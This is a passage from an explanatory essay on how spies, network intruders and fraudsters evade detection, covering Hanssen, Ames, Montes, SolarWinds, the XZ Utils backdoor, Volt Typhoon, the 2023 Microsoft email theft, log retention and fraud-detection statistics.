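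The Justice Department's Inspector General thought Kelley was an understandable suspect at first. But the FBI grew more certain of his guilt even though a long investigation produced no conclusive evidence. Investigators believed an objective, scientific process had identified him, and this belief shaped how they interpreted his ambiguous behaviour. Several senior managers doubted the case but deferred to the team. The FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented him as a KGB spy, and asked whether he could be prosecuted.

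The FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees during the search, although it had information suggesting that the spy might be one of them. One reason was pride, or at least reluctance to suspect colleagues. Poor records may have contributed. The joint team's 1993 report listed about 40 CIA employees with access to the lost Soviet operations but had no similar list for the FBI, and an investigator with names from only one agency is likely to look there.

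Because of the mistake, the CIA suspended Kelley for 21 months, and FBI agents told his daughter, who also worked for the CIA, that her father was a spy, according to The Week's *Brian Kelley, 1943–2011*. The Bulletin's *Brian Kelley, 68, U.S. agent accused of being KGB spy* (2011) reports that he also heard he might face a capital charge.

In spring 1999 Hanssen came across the investigation in the FBI's case database, where staff had mistakenly put many of its documents, and within a day he had found Kelley's name. He later told investigators that he wanted to "save" the CIA suspect by warning the KGB. This was one of his reasons for going back to spying, along with his debts.

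In late 2000 the FBI obtained a recording of the unknown spy talking to his handler and identified the voice as Hanssen's. No audit or interview had identified him. The Wanderer's *Spies, Truth, And Forgiveness*, by a columnist who knew Kelley, says the tape came from a defector whom the United States had paid well. The FBI then gave Hanssen a senior job at headquarters to watch him, and arrested him in February 2001 after he left a package for the Russians.

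### After Hanssen

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General made 21 recommendations in 2003, and its follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007), found significant progress on most of them. The FBI had introduced random polygraphs and better procedures for reporting security incidents. But it still had no working central store of adverse information about its employees, and its new information-security plan did not address Hanssen's ability to walk out with documents. The FBI had accepted only after several years of disagreement that one unit should do nothing except look for spies inside the bureau.

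The case of Leandro Aragoncillo, an FBI analyst in New Jersey, tested the reforms. On November 5, 2004, a colleague walked past his desk and saw the results of a database search for "Philippines" and "corruption". She was surprised, because his group worked on terrorism and he had just visited relatives in the Philippines. She told the office's Security Officer the same day, explaining that people had been more careful since the Hanssen case.

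The Security Officer doubted that there was a problem, reasoning that Aragoncillo's screen faced the room and nobody would misuse the system so publicly. He promised to monitor the situation but did not consider an audit. In March 2005 immigration officials asked about Aragoncillo's involvement in a friend's case, and the Security Officer did not connect this with the earlier concern. The FBI treated the matter as possible misconduct unrelated to security and did not audit his searches until around the start of July. Its counterespionage unit then began coordinating an espionage investigation almost immediately.

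Prosecutors said that Aragoncillo had downloaded and printed 101 sensitive documents in three and a half months for current and former Philippine officials. He received ten years in prison. The FBI had succeeded in persuading its staff to report suspicions, but a good report and a stored audit trail were useless until somebody compared them.

### Montes and what left no trace

Montes, a senior analyst at the DIA, spied for Cuba. The FBI arrested her ten days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to its case history, which Infinite Women's *Ana Belén Montes* republishes. She memorised what she read at work and typed it up on her own laptop in the evening instead of taking documents home. A search of her bag would therefore have found nothing, and a log of the files she opened would mostly have shown normal work for an analyst.

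In 1996 a colleague told a DIA security official of a feeling that Montes might be under Cuban influence. The official interviewed Montes, who admitted nothing, and he filed the matter away. This was defensible because a feeling is weak evidence. But he kept the record, and when he learned four years later that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent, he remembered her. Hanssen's personnel and security files, by contrast, contained no record of his breaches.

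The FBI had been working from fragments of information about an unknown person. One concerned a Toshiba laptop, and ClearanceJobs reported that linking it to Montes took years. An FBI agent on the case described putting the fragments into a matrix to find someone who fitted them all, while trying not to alert the suspect (quoted in SPYSCAPE's *Ana Montes*). The same method had worked on Ames, with stronger evidence. Many people own a Toshiba laptop and many can read secret reports on Cuba, but each additional fact leaves fewer people who fit.

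### How the steps got through

| Spy | Unreviewed | Approved | Flagged and dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanssen | Database searches; documents he carried out; cash deposits | His explanation for breaking into a colleague's computer | Password-breaking software; his brother-in-law's report; the breach with the defector |
| Ames | Bags of documents; many of the meetings after mid-1985 | Contact with Soviet officials; both polygraphs; the 1991 reinvestigation | Missing meeting reports; concern about his spending in Rome |
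| Montes | Memorising and retyping documents | Her ordinary access to reports on Cuba | The 1996 suspicion |

The 1989 tip about Ames doesn't fit neatly into any of the columns. The CIA took it seriously but then did not pursue it for months at a time, because the one investigator responsible for it also had several other leads.

The FBI could have reviewed more of Hanssen's steps by reading logs it already kept. More checks would have helped less against Ames, who passed most of the ones he faced. The CIA needed its reviewers to compare their results. Ames's polygraph examiner in 1991 did not have the findings of the background investigation, which reached the CIA's security office on the day of the first test. Even excellent controls on documents would have failed against Montes, and the DIA's best chance was to keep a vague suspicion on file until it had something to compare it with.

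### What closer monitoring costs

Hanssen said after his arrest that he would never have spied "if I had thought that the risk of detection was very great". He named financial disclosure as the measure most likely to have deterred him. Ames said he might not have started spying in 1985 if he had known a polygraph was coming the next year. Convicted spies have reasons to blame their employers, but Hanssen's behaviour fits his statement. He broke off contact in December 1991, as a new search for spies was beginning. He attributed the break to guilt and confession to priests, but the Inspector General doubted this explanation.

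A check that fails to catch a spy can help the spy. Ames said that passing a polygraph test in 1986 gave him confidence, and his 1991 result made investigators less suspicious of him. The SEC's examinations of Madoff similarly made investors less suspicious of him.

Besides Kelley, at least one other innocent person suffered. In 1988 the CIA investigated an employee in its Soviet division who spent far more than a government salary and had trouble with polygraphs. The money came from a spouse's inheritance, but the CIA still removed the employee from sensitive work. The inquiry also took the only investigator on the lost cases away from them for a year. The employee's record looked much like that of Ames, who also attributed his money to his wife's family. In another inquiry, an investigator who had reviewed 90 people and picked out ten suspects complained of "so many problem personalities"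 that nobody stood out.

Excessive suspicion can also damage an agency's ability to find spies. James Angleton, who ran CIA counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, became convinced that the KGB had penetrated the agency and distrusted almost all Soviet sources and the officers who recruited them. The CIA fired several officers unjustly and later compensated some of them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the reaction against Angleton left counterintelligence weak and unpopular, particularly in the Soviet division, where Ames went to work.

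After Ames's arrest, the FBI's top managers turned down random polygraphs largely because they feared false positives. The fear was reasonable because spies are so rare that even a fairly accurate test would mostly accuse innocent people. But it was a much weaker reason not to read the audit trail. A polygraph reaction gives an innocent employee nothing to refute, while an odd search or deposit raises a specific question that a bank, a court or a supervisor can often answer. The employee of 1988 could prove the inheritance, but Kelley had no comparable way to prove that he had not warned Bloch.

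Better routine records might also have spared Kelley some of his ordeal. The FBI began looking for a culprit after the damage was done, without knowing which of its own agents had seen the files. Regular audits would have reduced every employee's privacy, but they would have revealed Hanssen's searches.

The people who run such a programme also need to be monitored. Hanssen and Ames both worked in counterintelligence, and Hanssen learned about the investigation into his own spying from the investigators' files. In 2003, the Inspector General found that the FBI still left it to the agents in charge of each case to review database access, instead of giving the job to an outsider.

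## Intrusions that look like ordinary work: SolarWinds, XZ Utils and Volt Typhoon

Unlike Hanssen, Ames and Montes, an outsider who breaks into a computer network starts without authorised access. The intruder has to acquire something the network already accepts, such as an employee's password or a piece of approved software. The access controls then let the intruder through as they would a member of staff.

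An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled group, usually backed by a government, that stays inside a network undetected for a long time. The time between the break-in and its detection is called the dwell time.

### Why an intruder resembles an administrator

A long intrusion passes through several stages, and each has an innocent counterpart in the daily work of an IT department.

| Stage | What the intruder wants | What it can look like |
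|---|---|---|
| Getting in | A first foothold | A software update, or an employee logging in |
| Staying in | Another way back if the first one closes | An employee registering a new phone |
| Gaining wider access | An administrator's powers | IT staff changing someone's permissions |
| Moving around | The machines that hold something valuable | An administrator doing maintenance |
| Taking data | Copies of files or messages | A backup, or an email program fetching new mail |

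Suppose a log correctly records that an administrator's account copied a server. A reviewer who has only the log cannot tell whether the administrator made the copy or a thief used the administrator's password, but could find out by asking the administrator.

Many intruders also use the tools already on a network instead of bringing their own software, a practice known as "living off the land". Traditional antivirus programs look for known malicious files, and these intrusions may not involve any. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, covers four espionage campaigns in which the intruders posed as legitimate users. In each campaign they stayed inside some of the networks for several years.

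### SolarWinds: a genuine signature on a tampered update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program organisations use to monitor and manage their networks. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into the company as early as January 2019, according to HSToday's *GAO Reviews Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents*. The intruders hid their own code in Orion updates, which customers downloaded between March and June 2020. The update's release notes listed "bug fixes, increased stability and performance improvements", according to WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*.

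A digital signature lets a customer confirm that a file came from the holder of a particular secret key and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. The intruders added their code to SolarWinds' updates before the company signed them, so a careful customer who checked the signature would have found it valid and installed the update. By installing it, customers approved the step that let the intruders in.

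SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. According to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*, SolarWinds said the intruders went on to exploit fewer than 100 of them, and nine federal agencies were among the victims. The Washington Times (2021) gave a slightly higher total of nine agencies and 100 companies.

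This restraint made the campaign harder to spot. If 100 of 18,000 customers suffered a deeper break-in, that was about 0.6% of them. An investigator who asked ten customers at random whether they had suffered one would have had about a 95% chance of finding no cases, even if all ten answered truthfully.

The Justice Department came close to finding the intrusion in late May 2020. It noticed that a server running a trial version of Orion was communicating with an unfamiliar outside system, according to a WIRED investigation quoted in Schneier's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023). Another passage from the investigation, reproduced in beSpacific's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*, says that the department's investigators contacted SolarWinds and pointed to a specific file. The company's engineers looked for a vulnerability in their code but found none. After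 weeks of correspondence, the two sides stopped talking without an explanation for what the department had seen. Schneier, a security writer, concluded that the department had ignored what it found, which seems too harsh given that its investigators pursued the matter with SolarWinds for weeks.

The investigators suspected that hackers had exploited a mistake in Orion, so the engineers searched for one. They assumed that the program on the server was the one SolarWinds had written, much as the SEC assumed that Madoff's trades were real when it asked about front-running. Two security companies, Volexity and Palo Alto Networks, also traced suspicious activity to Orion servers in 2020 without finding the cause.

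### The second phone

Mandiant, then part of the security company FireEye, was helping the Justice Department investigate its breach that summer. Mandiant itself installed the infected software on July 28, according to WIRED.

FireEye noticed the intruders in late November, about four months later. Its chief executive described the discovery to Congress in Mandia (2021), *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*. Employees logging in remotely needed a password and a code from their phone. An alert showed that someone had registered a second phone to one employee's account. This was common whenever a popular new model came out, so the staff could easily have assumed that the employee had bought one. Instead, they followed up and found that the employee had not registered the phone.

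More than 100 employees then worked on the investigation almost around the clock for weeks. They found that the intruders had gone after specific people and information rather than searching indiscriminately. CyberScoop reported that the intruders used a specific username and password for each account they broke into, which would have made each login look more like its owner's. FireEye announced the breach on December 8, still without knowing how it had started.

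The investigators had exhausted almost every other lead before they reverse-engineered the SolarWinds software on one of their servers and found the hidden code. Few organisations have the skills to do this. FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12 and published its findings the next day. Mandia testified that the other victims had not known about the intrusion until law enforcement or a company such as FireEye or Microsoft told them.

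### XZ Utils: two years of useful work

The SolarWinds intruders abused customers' trust in a company, while someone in the XZ Utils case spent more than two years earning trust as an individual.

XZ Utils is a set of free data-compression programs included in almost every version of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement. Hundreds more changes followed, most of them useful. Collin reviewed the early ones and accepted them, as a careful reviewer should have.

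In 2022 several little-known accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should bring in another maintainer. He replied that health problems had limited what he could do. Many people who later studied the complaints suspected they were part of the same operation, though nobody has proved it. By early 2023 Jia Tan could approve changes and publish new versions, and was the main reviewer of their own work.

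The version of XZ Utils released in February 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let anyone with the right key run commands on many Linux servers. Part of the backdoor was in the packaged release but missing from the public code, where most reviewers would have looked. Someone could have found the difference by comparing the two, but volunteers seldom had a reason to.

The backdoor did leave traces. Engineers at Red Hat, a Linux company, saw unexpected warnings from a program that checks for memory errors. They told the maintainers, and Jia Tan helped resolve the problem and released a new version. The engineers were right to report the warnings, but they accepted an explanation from the person who had caused them. Hanssen's managers had made a similar mistake when they accepted his explanation for breaking into a colleague's computer.

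Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor in March 2024. He was running speed tests on a pre-release version of Linux and wanted little else running on the machine. Remote logins were using more processor time than they should have, and each took about half a second longer than before. Freund also remembered odd warnings from a few weeks earlier. He traced the delay to XZ and announced his finding on March 29, before the backdoored version had reached most of the stable releases that companies run on their servers.

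Jia Tan's two years of good work were reasonable evidence of skill. They were also some evidence of good intentions, because few attackers would spend that long on unpaid programming. But a patient attacker would submit the same useful changes as an honest volunteer, so another hundred good changes would do almost nothing to help a reviewer tell the two apart. The work also gave little evidence of what Jia Tan would do with the power to publish releases, since nobody can abuse that power before having it.

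### North Korean IT workers

North Korean IT workers take remote jobs under false or stolen identities and send their wages to the regime. Their employers pay them for the useful work they do while waiting for an opportunity, whereas the XZ attacker had to do such work for nothing.

In July 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains people to resist online scams, disclosed that it had hired one of these workers as a software engineer. It had interviewed the candidate four times by video, and its background check found no problem because the identity belonged to a real American. The company discovered the deception only because the new employee began loading malicious software as soon as the work laptop arrived.

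A worker who simply does the job gives an employer much less to notice. Christina Chapman of Arizona kept employers' laptops in her home so that workers abroad seemed to be logging in from the United States. Prosecutors said the scheme had deceived more than 300 companies, and in 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Mandiant found that several of the workers it investigated in 2025 had stayed in their jobs for more than a year. Malicious insiders accounted for 6% of the intrusions whose origin it could identify, and most of those insiders were North Korean IT workers.

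### Volt Typhoon: at least five years

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-backed group that breaks into American infrastructure networks. When Microsoft first described the group publicly, in May 2023, it said the group had been active since mid-2021. But in February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI reported that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The agencies had confirmed break-ins at organisations in communications, energy, transport and water.

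The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, because its choice of targets and its behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage. A spy has to collect documents and send them out, and each transfer risks detection. An intruder preparing for sabotage can stay mostly inactive for long periods, apart from checking that the access still works.

Volt Typhoon mostly used real accounts and the victims' own administrative tools, so access controls approved its logins and most of what it did afterwards went unreviewed. One victim, a small public electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, learned of the intrusion from the FBI in November 2023. Dragos, a security company that worked with the utility, reported that the intruders had been in the network for more than 300 days.

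### The State Department's extra log

In May and June 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. These details come from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts.

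When someone logs in to an online mailbox, the system issues a token, a digital pass that other computers check before letting that person in. Storm-0558 had obtained a secret key that Microsoft used to sign tokens, so it could make its own. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in 2021. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software meant that tokens signed with it could open government and business mailboxes too. The mail system checked each forged token, found a valid signature and approved it.

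The State Department had paid for a more expensive licence that included a log of access to mailbox items. Its security team worked out which applications normally used the mailboxes and wrote rules to raise an alert when anything else did. One of these rules, called "Big Yellow Taxi", produced several alerts on June 16. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The team ranked the event as only moderately serious, but investigated it and contacted Microsoft the same day.

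The analysts soon noticed that the affected accounts belonged to people preparing the Secretary of State's sensitive trip to Beijing. This pattern was harder to explain as a technical problem than unusual access to a single account would have been.

Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had used stolen passwords or infected devices. British investigators, following similar advice, spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices, which turned out to be irrelevant. Microsoft recognised the forged tokens on June 26, ten days after the State Department's call. After Microsoft disabled the key, no legitimate system had any reason to use it, so every further attempt to sign in with it came from the intruders and could be used to trace their activity.

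Few if any other victims had bought the same logs. The Commerce Department learned of its own breach from Microsoft a week after the State Department's discovery. Microsoft switched on the additional logging, which could record only activity from then on. Commerce first heard that the intruders had taken data on June 21. Microsoft later supplied logs that put the first access on June 6.

### How long intruders stay

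In 2025 the median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations was 14 days, meaning that half of the intrusions lasted longer than that before anyone detected them. The median had been 416 days in 2011 and 11 days in 2024. It varied with who noticed:

| Who first reported the intrusion | Share of 2025 cases | Median dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 9 days |
| An outside body, such as the police or a security company | 34% | 25 days |
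| The attacker, usually in a ransom note | 14% | 7 days |

An organisation would not necessarily cut its dwell time from 25 days to 9 by relying on its own staff, because the intrusions that staff find are probably easier to detect than those left for outsiders. The figures in the table also depend on the intruders' aims. A criminal who locks a company's files and demands money wants the company to know, and ransomware cases had a median dwell time of nine days.

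The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT-worker cases, almost nine times the overall median and close to the four months that FireEye took in 2020. About 6% of all intrusions in 2025 had lasted more than a year. Mandiant attributed the rise in the overall median largely to the number of espionage and IT-worker cases. It did not consider AI a direct cause of breaches in 2025, although attackers had begun to use AI agents to carry out intrusions.

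These numbers cover only intrusions that somebody found and asked Mandiant to investigate. Investigators can also date the start of an intrusion only as far back as the surviving evidence goes.

### What happens when the logs run out

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor that a suspected Chinese espionage group has planted on network equipment, much of which cannot run standard monitoring software. Mandiant found that these intrusions lasted 393 days on average. This is a mean, which a few very long cases can raise, so it isn't directly comparable with the medians above. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days to save money.

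Suppose an intruder gets in on day 1, steals an administrator's password on day 10, and is discovered on day 393. If logs are kept for 90 days, the oldest surviving entry is from day 304. Records of more than three-quarters of the intrusion are gone, including the break-in and the password theft. The remaining entries show the administrator's account being used roughly as it has been for months.

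Further investigation cannot recover this history, because many different histories would have left the same records for the last 90 days. The intruder might have come in through a faulty router, a supplier's account or a stolen laptop. The organisation therefore cannot be sure that it has blocked the route the intruder used, or that only the administrator's password needs replacing. It also cannot tell what the intruder copied in the first ten months, and may have to assume the worst when it informs customers or regulators.

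Short retention also makes detection harder. A rule like the State Department's compares current activity with normal activity, and an organisation that bases its idea of normal on the last 90 days will count the intruder's habits as normal.

The investigation of the 2023 email theft ran into these limits even though the State Department caught the theft within weeks. Microsoft dated the first access to May 15, but it relied on logs that it normally kept for 30 days, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the stolen key. In September 2023 it announced that the group had probably taken the key from a file saved during a system crash, but it later acknowledged that it had found no such file containing the key. When the Board finished its review, nine months after the discovery, Microsoft still did not know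 how or when the group had stolen the key.

After SolarWinds, six federal agencies said they could not produce and keep enough data to determine what had happened on their networks, according to a government audit quoted by House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022). The audit also warned that the intruders might still have undiscovered access.

Keeping every record forever would be very expensive. Mandiant suggests storing the most important ones for longer, such as those that show who logged in and who gained new permissions. The executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) recommends keeping administrative logs from network equipment for at least a year. Logs kept for only a year would still miss the first month of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion.

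An intruder who controls a machine can delete or alter the logs on it, and Mandiant has seen a suspected state-backed group do so. Copying the logs promptly to a separate system makes them a more independent source, provided the intruder can't write to that system too. The separate system can also raise an alarm when a machine stops sending logs.

### Small anomalies and good luck

FireEye, Freund and the State Department each first noticed something with a plausible innocent explanation. People buy new phones, software gets slower, and unfamiliar programs sometimes open mailboxes for good reasons. These cases stood out because somebody checked the explanation against a source the intruder did not control. FireEye could ask its employee about the new phone, but the engineers who saw the warnings from XZ had unknowingly asked the attacker.

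The intruders also left evidence in places they had overlooked or could not avoid. The XZ attacker hid the code from people who would read it, but running the code still took processor time. CISA recreated most of the 2023 email theft and concluded that the group could not have avoided generating the log entries the State Department was watching. Clifford Stoll's 75-cent billing error was a similar clue decades earlier.

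Luck mattered most in the XZ case. Freund was not looking for a backdoor, and said afterwards that finding it had taken a lot of coincidences. If the backdoor had been faster, or the engineer less curious, the code might have spread to many servers before anyone examined it.

Luck played a more mixed role in the discovery of the SolarWinds campaign. One of the victims happened to be a company that investigated break-ins, and senators later worried that the government might never have found the campaign by itself, as The Washington Times reported. But a campaign against many victims also gives defenders many chances to discover it. If each of 100 victims independently has a 1% chance of discovering the campaign, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. With ten victims, the chance falls to about 10%. Defenders as a group therefore need less luck than any one victim does, as long as the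 victim who discovers the campaign tells the others.

The State Department depended less on chance because its team had bought the log and spent three years learning what unusual mailbox access looked like. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies give all customers the basic logs needed to detect intrusions, at no extra charge. Microsoft had already promised in July 2023 to make more of its logs available without the premium licence. Analysing the logs is a separate expense, and the Board heard that few organisations had studied the mailbox log in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to do so.

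## How such cases come to light: detection rates, false alarms and the cases never found

A slow login led to the discovery of the backdoor in XZ Utils, and a financial crisis exposed Madoff's fraud. Such cases are a poor guide to how frauds and intrusions usually come to light, because they are famous partly for being unusual. Surveys of many cases are a better guide, though they too cover only discovered cases.

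### What fraud examiners report

For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveyed examiners around the world. It asked each to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025 in which someone defrauded the organisation they worked for. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402. A case counted only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud.

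The median fraud lasted 12 months and cost $104,000. The typical fraud is probably smaller than that, since each examiner picked their largest case.

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Examination of documents | 5% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
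| Accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Surveillance | 2% | 6 months |
| Notification by police | 2% | 24 months |
| Confession | 1% | 14 months |

Other methods account for the remaining 5%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%.

External auditors checked the accounts of 83% of the victim organisations but were the first to find the fraud in only 2% of cases. This partly reflects the purpose of an external audit, which is to establish whether the accounts as a whole are reliable. A theft of $104,000 makes little difference to the accounts of a large company. Automated monitoring also found few frauds, although about half of the organisations had some form of data monitoring.

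These percentages are shares of detected frauds, so they don't measure how well each method works. The study includes only confirmed frauds, so it can't show how many tips were mistaken or how many frauds the auditors and software missed.

Losses rose steeply with time:

| How long the fraud lasted | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
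| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 |
| More than 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

Longer frauds caused larger losses partly because the thief had more time to steal, but they also tended to involve more senior people. Owners and executives typically went undetected for 23 months and took about $20,700 a month, compared with eight months and about $6,300 a month for ordinary employees. The table therefore probably exaggerates how much an organisation would save by catching a given fraud sooner.

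Comparisons of how long frauds last by detection method have a similar problem. ACFE suggests that active methods such as surveillance can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones such as a call from the police. That may be true, but surveillance may also catch mainly simple frauds that would have come out soon anyway, while the police may hear mainly about frauds that everyone else has missed.

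ACFE's figures do not support at least one of its conclusions, that employees with fraud-awareness training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud. ACFE bases this on the fact that 71% of the employees who submitted such tips had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the victim organisations trained their employees, so trained employees would have supplied about two-thirds of the tips even if training made no difference. Allowing for this, trained employees were about 1.2 times as likely to submit one as untrained ones.

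### Who exposes large corporate frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied much larger cases. They started with shareholder lawsuits against American companies with more than $750 million in assets and removed the suits that seemed frivolous, which left 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004. They then read about 800 news articles on each case to work out who first brought it to light.

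In about 30% of cases the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. In the other 152 cases, no single group dominated. Employees exposed 17%, short sellers (investors who bet that a share price will fall) about 14%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%. For Enron, the researchers credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, whose letter had stayed inside the company.

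Employees, industry regulators and financial analysts learn a great deal about a company through their ordinary work, whereas a securities regulator has to seek that information out. But people who know about a fraud also need a reason to reveal it. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost that client the same year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way.

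Rewards seem to make employees more likely to report fraud. An American law gives people who reveal fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money recovered, and health-care companies get much of their income from the government. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries, and the gap remained after they allowed for other differences between industries. This suggests that employees elsewhere know about frauds they never report.

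Auditors also became more active after the Enron scandal and a 2002 auditing standard that gave them more responsibility for finding fraud, and their share of the exposures rose from 6% to 24%. Some of that rise could reflect fewer exposures by other people, but it seems unlikely that auditors had simply been unable to see fraud before.

### The frauds nobody finds

The concealment of every known fraud eventually failed, and frauds that were never found may be quite different. Suppose 200 frauds are under way in an industry. In 100 of them, a colleague can see that something is wrong, and half of those colleagues report it. The other 100 leave traces only in the accounts, and auditors find five of them. A survey of the 55 known cases would show that tips uncovered 91% of them, although colleagues had no way to notice half of the 200 frauds. Mandiant's figures on how long intruders stay in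 networks also leave out the intrusions that nobody discovered.

Frauds that fail immediately are also missing from the record. A clerk who refuses to pay a false invoice may stop a large theft before it starts, without anyone writing a report about it. Histories of major frauds therefore include far more failures than successes of reviewing individual steps.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how many frauds stay hidden. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies in 2001. After the Enron scandal destroyed the firm, its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to search for any fraud that Andersen had missed. Journalists, investors and the companies' own directors also looked harder.

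The researchers compared these companies with those that had used other auditors. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light in the following two years or so. Nobody expected Andersen to collapse, so companies could not have improved their behavior in anticipation of the extra scrutiny.

The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients had been as likely as other companies to commit fraud, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of the fraud among them. Any difference between the two groups then comes from how hard people looked:

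share of fraud normally detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

For example, if fraud was found at 6% of the former Andersen clients and 2% of the other companies, the true rate would be 6% in both groups, and normal scrutiny would be catching a third of the fraud.

The researchers' best estimate was that 33% of frauds come to light, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives a true rate of about 10%, with an interval from 7% to 14%.

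The assumption that Andersen's clients were typical is well supported. On eight measures of fraud or fraud risk from 1998 to 2000, they looked no worse than other companies. From 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, the two groups no longer differed by a statistically significant amount.

The scrutiny is much less likely to have exposed every fraud. If it exposed only 80%, normal scrutiny would catch about 26% of fraud instead of 33%. Dyck and colleagues therefore describe 10% as a lower bound.

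The estimate of hidden fraud could also be too high. Companies nearly always settle these lawsuits, so no court decides whether they meant to deceive. After Enron, auditors and lawyers may have treated honest mistakes as fraud more often, especially at companies that Andersen had audited.

The result also depends on what counts as fraud. The 33% figure comes from 168 corrections to published accounts and only 21 frauds that auditors exposed. For the lawsuits behind the 3.4% figure, the estimated detection rate was 47%, which would put the true rate nearer 7% than 10%. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), estimated that only a quarter of frauds came to light and that one large company in seven was committing fraud. The exact numbers are uncertain, but on all four measures in the published paper, about half or more of the misconduct stayed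 hidden.

### Ten spies among 100,000 employees

An organisation that looks for hidden cases has to check many innocent people. Suppose an agency has 100,000 employees, of whom ten are spies. It gives everyone a test that flags 99% of spies and 1% of innocent people. The test will flag about ten spies and 1,000 innocent employees, so a flagged employee has about a 1% chance of being a spy.

The test is still informative. The odds that a randomly chosen employee is a spy are 1 to 9,999, and failing the test multiplies them by 99, because a spy is 99 times as likely to fail as an innocent person. But spies are so rare that this raises the odds only to about 1 to 101. If investigating each person takes a week, one investigator would need about 20 years to get through the list.

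A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. Here all the tests have the same accuracy, and the agency investigates only the people who fail every test:

| Tests | Spies flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Two, independent | 9.8 | 10 | 50% |
| Three, independent | 9.7 | 0.1 | 99% |
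| Two, where half of the innocent people who fail one also fail the other | 9.8 | 500 | 2% |

Repeating a polygraph would probably resemble the last row, because someone who reacts out of nervousness once may well do so again. Bank records would make a better second test, since nervousness doesn't cause unexplained deposits. The agency would also have to examine the records of only about 1,010 people, so it could afford a slow and expensive check.

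Requiring two failures misses many spies when the tests are less sensitive. If each test catches 70% of spies, an agency that acts only when someone fails both will catch about half. An agency can also tolerate many more false alarms if it responds by reading bank statements than if it suspends people, as the CIA did with the officer whom the FBI wrongly suspected in Hanssen's place.

The same test would work much better on large companies if about 10% of them are committing fraud. Among 1,000 companies, it would flag 99 of the 100 guilty ones and nine of the 900 innocent ones, so a flagged company would have a 92% chance of being guilty. Investigators therefore have more reason to pursue a red flag at a large company than an equally strong one about an intelligence officer.

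### Rita Crundwell and compulsory leave

Some organisations check for fraud by making employees take leave while somebody else does their job. Rita Crundwell's theft in Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 16,000 people, shows how this can work.

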